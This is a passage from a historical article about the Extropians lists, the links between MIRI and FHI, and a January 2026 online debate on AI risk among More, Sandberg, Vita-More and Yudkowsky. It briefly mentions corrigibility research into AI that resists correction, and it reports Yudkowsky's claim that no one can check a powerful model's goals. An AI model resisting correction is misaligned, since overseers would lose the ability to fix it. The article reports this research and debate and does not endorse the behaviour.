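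Dai noticed an overlap between his own mailing list and the Singularity Institute that complicates both explanations. His list was about the idea that all possible universes exist, and when he launched it he had cited Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. By March 2010 Bostrom and Tegmark were advisers to the institute, and Schmidhuber had spoken at its annual summit. Dai concluded that the two unusual subjects, his list's and the institute's, tended to attract the same people. Such people might have found one another without the Extropians list. But Dai also discovered that many people at the institute had been reading his own list for years, so that list may have helped introduce them.

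In the 2010s, cooperation between FHI and MIRI depended less on old members of the lists. FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by MIRI in November 2013, and ten people from MIRI attended another in Oxford in 2016. Staff from the two institutes wrote a paper in 2015 on "corrigibility", the problem of designing an AI that does not resist correction. Of its four authors, only Yudkowsky was well known from the 1990s lists. The organisations remained separate, and LessWrong users compared them as alternative places to donate.

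The second explanation therefore covers more of the evidence for the years after 2005. The lists had supplied a few people who knew and respected one another's work, but those people built separate institutions with outside money and mostly new staff.

### The reunion debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) compares the event to a revival of the old list. Its author openly identifies with what the article calls the "hardline pro-AI camp", which may affect its summary of Yudkowsky's opponents.

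Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He said that nobody can inspect a large language model well enough to know why it does what it does, so nobody can ensure that a much more powerful one has the right goals. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He proposed an international treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Even if the policy led to a conventional war, he would call it a success if humanity survived.

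Max More emphasised the risk of not building AI. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he said, and advanced AI could help to prevent it. Another argument on his side was that several imperfect safeguards might together be enough, because their gaps would fall in different places, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. People could also prepare defences against particular dangers, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, or enhance their own brains to keep up with the machines. Yudkowsky was sceptical of the last idea. Mindplex often attributes these arguments to "other participants", so it is unclear how many of the arguments Sandberg accepted.

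In 1998 More and Yudkowsky disagreed about the speed of progress, but both wanted the technology. They disagree much more now, because Yudkowsky has reversed his position while More has stayed close to his.

Vita-More told the other speakers that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." Four speakers in a public debate are not a representative sample of former members, and organisers tend to invite people who disagree. Still, More and Yudkowsky would have difficulty agreeing on an AI policy.

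They also returned to the question of who invented the paperclip example. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought it might have been him.
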